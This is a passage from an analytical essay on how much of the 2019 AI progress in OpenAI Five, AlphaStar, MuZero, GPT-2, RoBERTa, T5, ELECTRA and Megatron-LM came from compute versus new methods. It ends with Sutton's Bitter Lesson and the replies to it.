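The first run had used much of its compute while the game and the training setup were still changing. Dota's publisher released three new versions of the game during those ten months, with new items and a changed map. OpenAI added heroes, gave the program new information and let it make some decisions that scripts had handled. It also tested new training settings on the main run, because separate experiments of that size would have cost too much, and reversed the changes that failed.

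To avoid restarting training after each change, the team developed a set of techniques it called surgery. When the engineers added units to a layer, they set the new outgoing connections to zero. The enlarged network then behaved exactly like the old one, and training could gradually bring the new units into use. When they doubled the size of the network's memory in August 2018, they used very small random values instead, because units there that all started at zero would have stayed identical. When they let the network decide in all games at once whether to pay to revive a dead hero, it misused the option, and its whole strategy adapted to games full of such mistakes. After that, they introduced new controls gradually by raising the share of games that included them.

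The team roughly estimated that restarting training after each of about twenty major changes would have taken 40 months instead of ten. At 150 petaflop/s-days per restart, it would also have used about 3,000 petaflop/s-days of computation. The team acknowledged that in practice it would have made fewer changes.

The comparison shows that a program of that strength needed far less than 770 petaflop/s-days of compute once someone knew exactly what to train. It does not measure a fivefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, because both runs used the same learning algorithm. The first run trained for months on older versions of the game, and for its first eight weeks used a much smaller network, so part of its compute went to a different task from the one on which OpenAI compared the programs. Surgery may also have done lasting harm, since the first program levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun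 reached. There was only one run of each kind. A 98 per cent win rate against a single opponent is also weaker evidence of general strength than it seems, because programs trained by self-play can have weaknesses that only certain opponents exploit.

OpenAI could not have trained Rerun first, because the team found Rerun's design and settings through the first run. A laboratory attempting something new needs compute for both runs, here about 970 petaflop/s-days, plus all the smaller experiments. This supports OpenAI's case for a large budget, but gives less support to the idea that the finished system required that much compute.

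### The Rubik's cube hand

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI used the same training software and algorithm to teach a five-fingered robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. An existing program, the Kociemba solver, worked out the sequence of moves, and the network had to carry them out without dropping the cube. The team stated this plainly in the paper, though the title suggests that the network worked out the solution itself.

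All the training took place in simulation, since practice on a real robot is slow and wears it out. No simulation matches a real hand exactly, so a policy trained in just one tends to fail in reality. Domain randomisation addresses this by varying properties of the simulation, such as friction, gravity and cube size, until the policy works across the variations. People had previously chosen the ranges by hand. The new method, automatic domain randomisation, starts with a single setting measured on the real robot. It repeatedly picks one property, sets it to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. It widens the range if the average result is good enough and narrows it if the result is poor, so the training gets harder only as fast as the policy improves.

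To train a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, OpenAI used 64 GPUs and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each for several months. The program accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience, compared with 40,000 for OpenAI Five. The team changed the network and the simulation during training, so these figures do not give a reliable total in petaflop/s-days.

The results on the real hand do help to separate method from scale. In an easier task, the hand had to turn a plain block to one position after another. The first two rows below used the same amount of compute, and each figure is the average of ten trials:

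| Training | Block: goals reached in a row | Cube: moves completed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Automatic ranges, much longer and at larger scale | 32.0 | 26.8 |

With the block, the new method improved performance fivefold, and more training improved it by a further factor of 2.4. With the cube, the method only doubled a very poor result, while more training multiplied it by seven. These figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because it was compared with hand-chosen ranges that nobody had adjusted to the current robot. In OpenAI's previous project, people had spent months tuning such ranges, and the robot achieved 18.8 goals with the block.

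The cube test required 43 moves, of which 26 rotated a face and 17 turned the whole cube over. The best policy completed all of them in two trials out of ten, and at least half in six. Akkaya and colleagues noted that the test was longer than a typical solve, since almost every scrambled cube needs fewer than 26 rotations. Those trials used a cube with electronic sensors that measured the angle of each face. When the hand relied only on cameras, it completed half the sequence twice and never finished it.

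### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a war game in which each player runs an economy and commands an army, choosing at every step from about 10^26 possible actions. DeepMind reported in *AlphaStar* (January 2019) that its program had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to none each. The games used one map and one of the three playable races, which was not TLO's usual race.

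The obvious complaint was that the contest was unequal, because AlphaStar could see every visible unit on the map at once, while people have to move a camera. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute to MaNa's 390, but five days after the announcement DeepMind added that AlphaStar's effective speed in short bursts was sometimes higher than either human player's. The company maintained that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not faster clicks. A new version that had to use the camera lost an exhibition match to MaNa, but it had trained for only seven days, so the loss did not settle whether the earlier contest was unfair.

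Later experiments gave each side some support. Vinyals and colleagues trained simplified versions of the program under different speed limits and found that doubling the action limit made it slightly weaker, perhaps because it then focused on fine control at the expense of strategy. But switching an early version from a full view to a camera view reduced its win rate against the game's strongest ordinary built-in opponent from 96 to 87 per cent.

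AlphaStar first learned to imitate humans by predicting their actions in 971,000 recorded games, which by itself made it better than 84 per cent of ranked players. It then trained by reinforcement learning in a league designed to keep agents from cycling through the same strategies, as can happen in self-play. The main agents trained to beat every player in the league, including frozen copies of earlier players, and more often faced the opponents they struggled against. Some of the other agents, called exploiters, looked only for weaknesses in the main agents, while others looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. Exploiters did not need to be good all-round players, because their role was to expose weaknesses that the main agents could then practise defending.

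The final league trained 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's third-generation TPUs. Vinyals and colleagues describe the hardware but give no total in operations. If each of these eight-core TPUs had a top speed of about 0.42 petaflop/s and ran at the 33 per cent that OpenAI assumed in its estimates, the total is:

12 agents × 32 TPUs × 44 days × 0.42 petaflop/s × 0.33 ≈ 2,300 petaflop/s-days

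Half of AlphaStar's TPUs only chose actions, and the figure for OpenAI Five excludes that work. Excluding it for AlphaStar as well gives a figure of about 1,200, but this estimate is so rough that the two systems may well have used similar amounts of computing power.

Compute on this scale was evidently not enough without the new methods. In smaller experiments, the researchers rated different versions on a scale where a bot that never acts scores zero. A version trained without human games scored 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" bot, while one that used human games throughout scored 1,540. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised this to 1,824, although a league with more agents also takes more compute to train. OpenAI Five had needed no human games, so a method that was sufficient for one complex video game could not simply be applied to another.

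By October AlphaStar could play all three races, but it had to use the camera and was limited to 22 actions in five seconds. It played anonymously on the official European server, won 61 of its last 90 games against opponents assigned by the server, and reached Grandmaster, the highest league. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* put it in the top 0.15 per cent of the region's 90,000 players. This was a lesser result than beating the world champions, but AlphaStar achieved it in conditions much closer to the full game. TLO judged the new limits fair, though by then he was a member of the team and an author of the paper.

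Anonymity probably helped AlphaStar, since opponents could not study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure how well it would hold up against repeat opponents. In DeepMind's October post, *AlphaStar* (2019), MaNa said that as a professional he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

### MuZero

DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero chose its moves in Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by searching through possible continuations, which required a perfect simulator of the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero in November, a program that learns its own substitute for the simulator.

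MuZero's learned model consists of three neural networks. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state and the expected reward. The third uses a hidden state to estimate which moves look promising and who is likely to win. Together, these networks let MuZero search ahead without using the real game, running 800 simulated continuations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. During training, the model starts from a position in a recorded game and follows the next five moves. The training program then adjusts all three networks together to bring their predictions closer to the rewards that followed, the eventual result and the moves the search had favored. The hidden state does not have to resemble a real board, so the model can leave out whatever does not help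 to choose a move.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, with a smaller network. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, and it beat R2D2, the previous best program, in 42 of them. It trained on 20 billion frames of play, compared with 37.5 billion for R2D2.

Scale still mattered to MuZero. For each board game, DeepMind used 16 TPUs to train the networks and 1,000 to play the games they learned from. For each Atari game, it used 8 TPUs for training and 32 for play, over 12 hours. But the central advance was the learned model. To test the method at a fixed scale, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed MuZero's search and replaced its training targets with those of a standard method that does no planning, keeping the network size and amount of training the same. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, this version learned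 more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

MuZero searched without being given the rules, but it still trained by playing the real game, which supplied the legal moves in the current position and the final result. It therefore depended on a fast simulator for its training data as much as OpenAI Five did. The method also did not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. Nor could it learn a game in which it never came across a reward, however many times it played. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player must do a long series of things right before scoring, MuZero averaged zero points, while human testers averaged 4,753.

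## Language models of 2019

The language models of 2019 learned from text that people had already written, whereas the game-playing programs could generate new examples as they trained. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February, became the best known, but Google, Facebook and Nvidia also trained influential models, some much larger. Several of these teams changed one thing at a time and measured the result, so language offers better evidence than games of how much of the progress came from compute and how much from technique.

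### The transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Before 2017, the leading models were recurrent networks, which processed one token at a time and kept a running summary of the text so far. Each summary depended on the one before it, so a passage of 1,000 tokens took 1,000 sequential steps, however many chips were used.

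Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, replaced the running summary with self-attention, which connects every token in a passage directly to every other. For each token, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the key of every token in the passage, by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. This gives a score for each pair. The network converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values. For a whole passage at once, the calculation is

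Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per token, and d_k is the length of each key. Dividing by the square root of d_k keeps the scores from becoming so large that training stalls. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In the sentence "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", a trained network might give "trophy" a large weight when it processes "it". Each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel and then passes each token's result through a small ordinary network.

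Nearly all of the computation in self-attention is matrix multiplication, which accelerators do well, and within a layer the chips can work on every token at the same time. However, the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the passage's length, so a passage of 1,000 tokens requires a million comparisons. Vaswani and colleagues calculated that self-attention takes less arithmetic per layer than recurrence when the number of tokens in a passage is smaller than the number of values used to represent each token, as was usual in translation.

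On English-to-French translation, Vaswani and colleagues' larger model scored 41.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier single network had scored 40.6 with about five times as much training compute, and the best earlier group of networks working together had scored 41.3 with about fifty times as much. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that their training run took 2.3 × 10^19 operations, or 0.27 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI's estimate for the transformer, 0.089 petaflop/s-days, is a third of that, presumably because OpenAI assumed that the chips ran at a third of their top speed and Vaswani and colleagues assumed that they ran at full speed.

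### Pre-training on text

Training a translation model requires sentences paired with human translations, but pre-training a language model requires only text, because the text contains the answers. In the simplest form of pre-training, the model predicts the next token from the beginning of a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the token that follows. Developers can then fine-tune the model by training it briefly on a smaller set of labelled examples for a particular task.

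Recurrent networks can learn this way too, but transformers need far fewer sequential steps. A mask sets the attention weights of later tokens to zero, so the model cannot use the tokens it is meant to predict. *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) explains that the model can then make its predictions for an entire sequence in one forward pass. GPT-2 was trained on batches of 512 passages of 1,024 tokens each, so each update of its parameters was based on 524,288 predictions. Writing new text is still sequential, because each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next.

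Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, measured how much pre-training contributes. They trained one network directly on a range of tasks, and pre-trained an identical network before training it on the same tasks. Pre-training raised the score on GLUE, a set of English tests such as judging whether one sentence implies another, from 66.2 to 83.3. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, it raised the share of exactly right answers from 50 to 81 per cent. It made almost no difference to English-to-French translation, which already had plenty of training examples.

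### GPT-2

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues asked what a language model could do without fine-tuning. They reasoned that web pages contain natural examples of many tasks, such as a French phrase followed by its English translation, and that a large enough model would learn these tasks because doing them helps it predict the text.

In 2019, OpenAI trained four language models with few changes to the design of GPT, its model of the previous year. The largest, GPT-2, had more than ten times as many parameters as GPT. OpenAI also built a new collection of text, WebText. Because most web pages are poor training material, it included only pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. This produced about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. OpenAI left out Wikipedia because many tests draw on it.

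The table shows three of the tests. In LAMBADA, a model must predict the last word of a passage that people can complete only if they have read the earlier sentences. In the children's book test, it must choose which of ten nouns is missing from a story. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 20 is like choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better.

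| Parameters | Layers | LAMBADA (% right) | Children's book nouns (% right) | WikiText-103 (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 12 | 46.0 | 87.7 | 37.5 |
| 345 million | 24 | 55.5 | 92.4 | 26.4 |
| 762 million | 36 | 60.1 | 93.5 | 22.1 |
| 1,542 million | 48 | 63.2 | 93.3 | 17.5 |
| Best earlier result | | 59.2 | 85.7 | 18.3 |

GPT-2 set records on seven of eight text datasets, although OpenAI had not trained it on any of them. Overlap between the test passages and WebText, the model's training data, contributed very little to these results. When Radford and colleagues removed the overlapping examples from LAMBADA, one of the eight datasets, accuracy fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

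"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the GPT-2 paper, described the improvement with size as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the parameters adds about the same amount to the score. On LAMBADA, however, the gains shrank as the models grew. Each doubling added about six percentage points between the first and second models, four between the second and third, and three between the third and fourth. Later researchers looked for more exact formulas linking a model's error to its size and compute.

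All four models still underfit WebText, and this finding mattered most for OpenAI's plans. A model that has memorised its training text does much better on that text than on new text. GPT-2 did about equally well on both, its results on both improved with size, and further training was still helping. OpenAI could therefore expect a larger model or a longer run to predict text better, even without collecting more of it. Better prediction does not guarantee that a model becomes useful, and on several tasks GPT-2 was still poor:

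- Its summaries of news articles scored 21.4 on a measure of overlap with human summaries, while three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0.
- It scored 11.5 BLEU translating French into English, compared with 33.5 for the best system that had learned without translated examples. WebText contained only about 10 megabytes of French, so it is surprising that GPT-2 could translate at all.
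- It answered 4.1 per cent of factual questions correctly. Systems that could look up documents managed 30 to 50 per cent.

Larger models did better even at answering factual questions. The smallest model answered less than 1% of the questions correctly, and GPT-2 answered 5.3 times as many. But Radford and colleagues judged GPT-2's performance without fine-tuning "still far from use-able" in practice.

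GPT-2 supports the claim about compute less strongly than its place in OpenAI's March announcement suggests. Radford and colleagues varied the number of parameters but not the data or the method, so they could not tell how much of GPT-2's success came from its size and how much from WebText. They also did not publish the amount of compute they used. Their acknowledgments show that OpenAI already depended on others for hardware expertise, since they thanked ten Google employees for help with the training infrastructure, including Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer.

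### RoBERTa

Most researchers in 2019 were building on a different model, Google's BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). BERT is a transformer pre-trained to predict the 15 per cent of tokens hidden in a passage, using the text on both sides of each gap. It can't easily write text, but after fine-tuning it set records on eleven language tasks. Rival models followed within months. Each used a new method, and usually also more text and longer training, so it was unclear which of these had produced the improvement.

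In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) at Facebook and the University of Washington kept BERT's network and gap-filling task, and changed only how they trained it. They chose new gaps each time a passage came up, dropped a second task in which BERT judged whether two pieces of text belonged together, and used batches of about 8,000 passages instead of 256. Then they added more text, and finally trained for longer. MNLI is the part of GLUE that tests whether one sentence implies another, and SQuAD 2.0 is a version of SQuAD in which some questions have no answer.

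| Training run | Text (gigabytes) | Passages processed (billions) | MNLI | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 16 | 0.26 | 86.6 | 81.8 |
| RoBERTa, similar text | 16 | 0.8 | 89.0 | 87.3 |
| With more text | 160 | 0.8 | 89.3 | 87.7 |
| Three times as long | 160 | 2.5 | 90.0 | 88.7 |
| Five times as long | 160 | 4.1 | 90.2 | 89.4 |

The second row, which introduces the new recipe, accounts for about two thirds of the improvement, but much of that jump was probably due to extra compute. The first RoBERTa run processed three times as many passages as BERT, and longer ones on average, because BERT had used shortened passages for most of its training. When Liu and colleagues tested the changes to the recipe separately on a smaller BERT, none raised the MNLI score by more than 0.7 points. They concluded that BERT had been "significantly undertrained".

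On the smaller BERT, batches of 8,000 gave almost the same accuracy as batches of 256 for the same total compute, but needed only 31,000 steps instead of a million. The larger batches let Facebook spread the first full-sized run over 1,024 GPUs and finish it in about a day.

RoBERTa matched or beat XLNet, a rival that predicts the hidden tokens in a random order. But when trained on BERT's text for as many steps as BERT, XLNet scored 88.4 on MNLI and 87.8 on SQuAD 2.0, well ahead of BERT and close to the first RoBERTa run. XLNet's better method had improved on BERT roughly as much as that run had with about three times as much training.

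### T5 and a common budget

Raffel and colleagues at Google made the broadest comparison of the year. They turned every task into text so that one network could attempt all of them. For example, the network might receive "translate English to German: That is good." and have to write the German sentence. They called the network T5, short for Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer.

The team started with a standard model of 220 million parameters and altered one feature at a time. They pre-trained each version on the same number of tokens, about 34 billion, which is a quarter of BERT's total and less than two per cent of RoBERTa's. To see how much results varied by chance, they trained the standard model ten times and found a standard deviation of only 0.24 points on GLUE.

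All the designs in this table need about the same compute for each example:

| Design | Pre-training task | GLUE | SQuAD (% exactly right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks for reading and writing | Fill gaps | 83.3 | 80.9 |
| Separate networks for reading and writing | Continue the text | 79.6 | 76.0 |
| One network, sees the whole input | Fill gaps | 81.8 | 78.9 |
| One network, sees the whole input | Continue the text | 79.7 | 76.9 |
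| One network, sees only earlier tokens | Fill gaps | 74.7 | 61.1 |
| One network, sees only earlier tokens | Continue the text | 73.8 | 53.8 |

These are large differences for a fixed amount of compute. Raffel and colleagues also tried the first design with half as many layers, which halves the compute per example. This smaller model, which learned by filling gaps, scored 80.9 on GLUE, higher than a model that used twice the compute and learned by continuing text.

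Raffel and colleagues found that the details of gap-filling mattered much less than the choice to use it. Hiding 10, 15 or 25 per cent of the tokens gave GLUE scores between 82.8 and 83.3. They advised choosing among such variants mainly by how much computation each needed, and thought that more experiments of this kind might not bring significant gains.

GPT-2's design, shown in the last row of the table, ranked lowest. But T5's comparison tested only fine-tuned models, whereas OpenAI wanted a model that could attempt tasks without fine-tuning. The ranking might also change with scale. Raffel and colleagues acknowledged that changing one feature at a time could miss a method that works best in a larger model.

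"Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer" also compared ways to use four times as much compute, such as a larger network or more training steps, and found that additional pre-training can help. The final models used the best techniques from the paper's comparisons and had up to 11 billion parameters, seven times as many as GPT-2. They set records on many of the tests and were trained on parts of Google's TPU pods, supercomputers with 1,024 linked chips each.

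### ELECTRA

BERT's training task is wasteful because the model reads every token but learns only from the 15 per cent it has to predict. *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Stanford and Google submitted for review in 2019, presented a way to learn from every token.

ELECTRA trains two networks together. The smaller one fills gaps in a passage with plausible guesses. If the original is "the chef cooked the meal", it might produce "the chef ate the meal". The larger one then classifies every token as original or replaced. After pre-training, the developers discard the smaller network and fine-tune the larger one. The pair resembles a generative adversarial network, but the smaller network is trained to predict the original tokens rather than to fool the larger one. Clark and colleagues also tried training it to fool the larger one, and the results were worse.

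ELECTRA's developers built models between BERT and ELECTRA to find out why ELECTRA performed better. BERT scored 82.2 on GLUE and ELECTRA scored 85.0. A version of ELECTRA that learned only from the 15 per cent of tokens chosen for masking scored 82.4, so almost all of the gain came from learning from every token.

Clark and colleagues also estimated the training compute of several rival models on one scale. They counted the backward pass as costing the same as the forward pass, where OpenAI counted it as costing twice as much, so their totals are about a third lower than OpenAI's method would give. Comparisons among these models are unaffected:

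| Model | Petaflop/s-days | GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.2 | 84.0 |
| BERT, retrained by Clark and colleagues | 8.2 | 87.2 |
| RoBERTa, shorter run on the larger text collection | 7.4 | 87.9 |
| ELECTRA, shorter run | 8.2 | 89.0 |
| RoBERTa, full run | 37 | 88.9 |
| ELECTRA, full run | 36 | 89.5 |

ELECTRA's shorter run matched the full RoBERTa run with less than a quarter of the compute. This ratio is approximate because the two teams used similar but not identical text. The comparison may also understate ELECTRA's efficiency. Clark and colleagues suspected that their settings could be improved, because their retrained BERT did worse than the shorter RoBERTa run despite using slightly more compute.

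The technique helped most when compute was scarce. At equal compute, ELECTRA's lead over BERT was 4.8 points for a small model that trains on one GPU in four days, 2.9 for a medium-sized model and 1.8 for a large one. The small version also beat the original GPT, which used about 30 times as much compute. This is good evidence that a university group could do useful work on a single GPU. The lead may have narrowed partly because of the test itself, since a score near 90 leaves less room for improvement than one near 75.

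### Megatron-LM

ELECTRA saved compute, whereas researchers at Nvidia worked on how to use more of it on one model. Under data parallelism, the whole network has to fit in one chip's memory, along with the results of intermediate steps and, with the usual training methods, extra numbers for each parameter. In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) could fit a model with 1.2 billion parameters on one of Nvidia's 32-gigabyte V100 GPUs, while GPT-2 had 1.5 billion.

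Their solution was model parallelism, in which several chips share one copy of the network. They divided every layer, in a way that kept the chips from having to wait for one another too often. One part of a transformer layer multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a function f that is not a straight line, and multiplies the result by a second matrix B. With two chips, Shoeybi and colleagues cut A into a left and a right half and B into a top and a bottom half, so that

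f(XA)B = f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂

Each chip calculates one of the two terms, and the chips then exchange results once to add them. Cutting A the other way would have required another exchange before applying f, because f(a + b) is not the same as f(a) + f(b). Self-attention was easier to divide because its heads are already separate calculations, so each chip can take some of them. A full layer needs only two exchanges in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Other systems for splitting models required special compilers or rewritten code, while this one needed only a few additions to an ordinary program.

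The largest model had 8.3 billion parameters and was trained on 512 GPUs. Each copy of the model was split across eight GPUs, and 64 copies trained in parallel on different examples. A single GPU training the 1.2-billion-parameter model sustained 39 teraflop/s, 30 per cent of its top speed. The 512 GPUs together sustained 15.1 petaflop/s, 76 per cent of what 512 times the single-GPU rate would give if no time were lost to communication. (The paper elsewhere gives 74 per cent.) At the reported pace, the full run of 300,000 steps would take about nine days and use roughly 140 petaflop/s-days of computation.

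Splitting a model that already fits on one chip is much less useful. With the 1.2-billion-parameter model and a fixed batch size, eight GPUs were only three times as fast as one. The innovation was valuable because it made larger models possible. It depended on hardware with very fast links, the kind OpenAI had in mind when it wrote about AI supercomputers.

| Parameters | GPUs | WikiText-103 (perplexity) | LAMBADA (% right) |
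|---|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 64 | 19.3 | 45.2 |
| 2.5 billion | 128 | 12.8 | 61.7 |
| 8.3 billion | 512 | 10.8 | 66.5 |

Nvidia's largest model set records on both WikiText-103 and LAMBADA, but size was not the only reason. Nvidia's smallest model had a perplexity of 19.3 on WikiText-103, compared with 26.4 for OpenAI's model of about the same size. WikiText-103 consists of Wikipedia articles, and Nvidia had trained on Wikipedia, excluding the test articles, while OpenAI had excluded Wikipedia entirely. Nvidia's LAMBADA scores are also hard to compare with GPT-2's 63.2 per cent, because OpenAI reached that figure by filtering out words unlikely to end a sentence. Without the filter, GPT-2 scored 52.7 per cent.

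Model design, like chips and memory, was an obstacle to size. Google researchers had found that BERT got worse when they enlarged it beyond 336 million parameters. Shoeybi and colleagues traced the problem to the order of two operations within each layer, one that rescales the numbers and one that adds the layer's input back to its output. After they changed the order, larger models did better. On RACE, a set of reading questions from English exams in Chinese schools, accuracy rose from 83.0 per cent with 336 million parameters to 87.3 with 1.3 billion and 89.5 with 3.9 billion. The new order adds almost no computation to training, but without it the additional compute would have been wasted.

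### What more text contributed

More data went into nearly all of these models, and its effect is easy to misjudge. When Liu and colleagues gave RoBERTa ten times as much text but kept the number of steps the same, the MNLI score rose by only 0.3 points. That makes text look unimportant. But a longer run on a small collection has to go through the same passages again and again, and Raffel and colleagues measured what happens then. They kept the total at 34 billion tokens and shrank the collection:

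| Times the model saw each passage | GLUE | SQuAD (% exactly right) |
|---|---|---|
| No repeats | 83.3 | 80.9 |
| 64 | 82.9 | 81.0 |
| 256 | 82.6 | 79.8 |
| 1,024 | 79.6 | 76.3 |
| 4,096 | 76.3 | 70.9 |

RoBERTa's full training run processed about 2.2 trillion tokens. BERT's training text contains 3.3 billion, so RoBERTa would have gone through it more than 600 times, which is in the range where T5's results deteriorated. With ten times as much text, RoBERTa made fewer than 70 passes, an amount of repetition that did T5 little harm. The comparison is rough because RoBERTa and T5 differ in size and training task, and nobody trained a full-length RoBERTa on BERT's text, which would have settled the question. Still, the comparison suggests that extra text mattered in 2019 mainly because it let models keep improving with more compute.

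The selection of training text mattered as well as its quantity. Raffel and colleagues built their collection by discarding most of what they had downloaded from the web, including menus, error messages and duplicates. Training on the unfiltered version, which was eight times as large, lowered the GLUE score by 1.8 points. A 17-gigabyte collection of pages linked from Reddit, the method OpenAI had used for WebText, scored slightly higher on GLUE than their own 745 gigabytes, but it would run out sooner in a long training run. They considered additional text "cheap and easy" to obtain.

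Among these models, the one trained with the most compute was not always the best. ALBERT, a 2019 Google model that reuses the same parameters in every layer, took about 360 petaflop/s-days by Clark and colleagues' count. ELECTRA's full run took a tenth of that and scored higher on GLUE and SQuAD 2.0, but it needed more than four times the compute of ELECTRA's shorter run to reach those scores. RoBERTa, GPT-2 and the Megatron models also improved when their developers trained them for longer or made them larger. A better technique could make up for a severalfold difference in compute in 2019, but having more compute was still an advantage because developers with more of it could use the same technique.

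## The 2019 debate over computation and ideas

On 13 March 2019, two days after OpenAI announced its new company, Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay that made a broader case for computing power. He drew on 70 years of AI research, where OpenAI had cited two recent systems and a chart. Sutton (2019) concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a large margin. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week, and Max Welling, a machine learning professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied in April. In November François Chollet, an engineer at Google, attacked how the field measured its successes. These critics disputed how much human thought the successful systems still contained, and whether skill at a task was evidence of intelligence, but none of them denied that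 compute helps.

### Sutton's argument

The argument starts from the cost of a unit of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers nevertheless plan their work as if the amount of computation available to them were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge of the problem would be almost the only way to do better. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it perform better.

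Sutton named search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit. Search tries many possible moves or solutions, and learning adjusts a program in response to examples or rewards. Built-in knowledge, such as a chess master's rules of thumb, always helps in the short term and pleases the researcher who adds it, but later it stops helping and even gets in the way. A researcher could in principle pursue both approaches, but working on one takes time from the other, people become attached to their own approach, and hand-built knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale.

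Sutton's claim differed from OpenAI's. He relied on computation getting cheaper, which benefits anyone who has chosen a suitable method, even on a fixed budget. If the price halves every two years, the same money buys 32 times as much computation after ten years. OpenAI was describing a rise in spending and planning another. Moore's law would account for a factor of only seven in the 300,000-fold growth on OpenAI's chart. That leaves a factor of more than 40,000 for larger purchases, longer runs and chips better suited to neural networks.

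Either claim could therefore be true without the other. Sutton could be right about the long run even if OpenAI spent heavily on results that would be cheap ten years later. OpenAI's claim about 2019 doesn't depend on chips becoming cheaper.

Sutton said little about where general methods come from. In his account, speech recognition improved once computing power was plentiful and someone had worked out how to use it well. Working that out is algorithmic innovation, the other factor in OpenAI's sentence.

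### Chess, Go, speech and vision

Sutton's chess example was IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 through massive, deep search on special hardware. Its win dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. But Deep Blue also used human knowledge. Its designers chose the thousands of features it used to score positions, and grandmasters helped prepare its openings. Later chess programs fit the essay better. AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 from the rules alone. Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, adopted a learned method of scoring positions in 2020, and its developers later deleted the hand-written one.

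Go followed chess by about 20 years. Sutton wrote that all the effort to exploit human knowledge of Go proved irrelevant, or worse, "once search was applied effectively at scale". Faster computers alone did not make Deep Blue's kind of search effective in Go, because Go offers far more moves per turn than chess and nobody could write a good rule for scoring a position. Go programs needed a new kind of search, which samples possible continuations, and later networks that learned to judge positions. AlphaGo began by imitating human games, but AlphaGo Zero became stronger without them. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for Sutton's view, although DeepMind had also improved the network's design between the two programs.

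Sutton's account of speech recognition begins with a competition in the 1970s sponsored by DARPA, the American military research agency. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states and estimate from recordings how likely each state is to produce each sound. Sutton wrote that the statistical methods won, but they did not take over until the following decade. Harpy, the system that met DARPA's targets in 1976, searched a network that its builders had compiled from hand-written grammar and pronunciations. The long-term trend was still the one he described. Deep learning uses even less built-in knowledge and more computation, along with huge training sets. Sutton did not separate the contribution of the training sets from that of computation.

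Early computer vision programs looked for edges, simple solid shapes or other features that people had designed. Neural networks did without these features and kept little more than convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so a network can recognise a cat wherever it appears. Wikipedia's article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of 20 years of papers from CVPR, a leading vision conference, that found "a strong adherence" to Sutton's principles. Conference papers are weak evidence because they also reflect fashion.

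Sutton chose all four cases himself. Each has a clear measure of success and either a simulator or a large supply of recorded examples. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) accepted that compute and general methods keep winning, but asked what range of problems this holds for.

### Brooks and the total cost of a solution

Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that learning systems still relied on human ingenuity, which people had only moved elsewhere. He called it "sleight of hand" to leave this out.

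Brooks's leading example was convolution. People designed it so that a network would not have to learn that objects can appear anywhere in the frame, and Brooks thought that learning this would increase the computation required "by many orders of magnitude". Google researchers tested something close to this in 2020 with the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. When they trained it on ImageNet's million or so photographs, it did somewhat worse than good convolutional networks. When they pre-trained it on 300 million images, it did at least as well as the best of them and took less compute. So Brooks was wrong about the computation required, at least when 300 million images are available for training.

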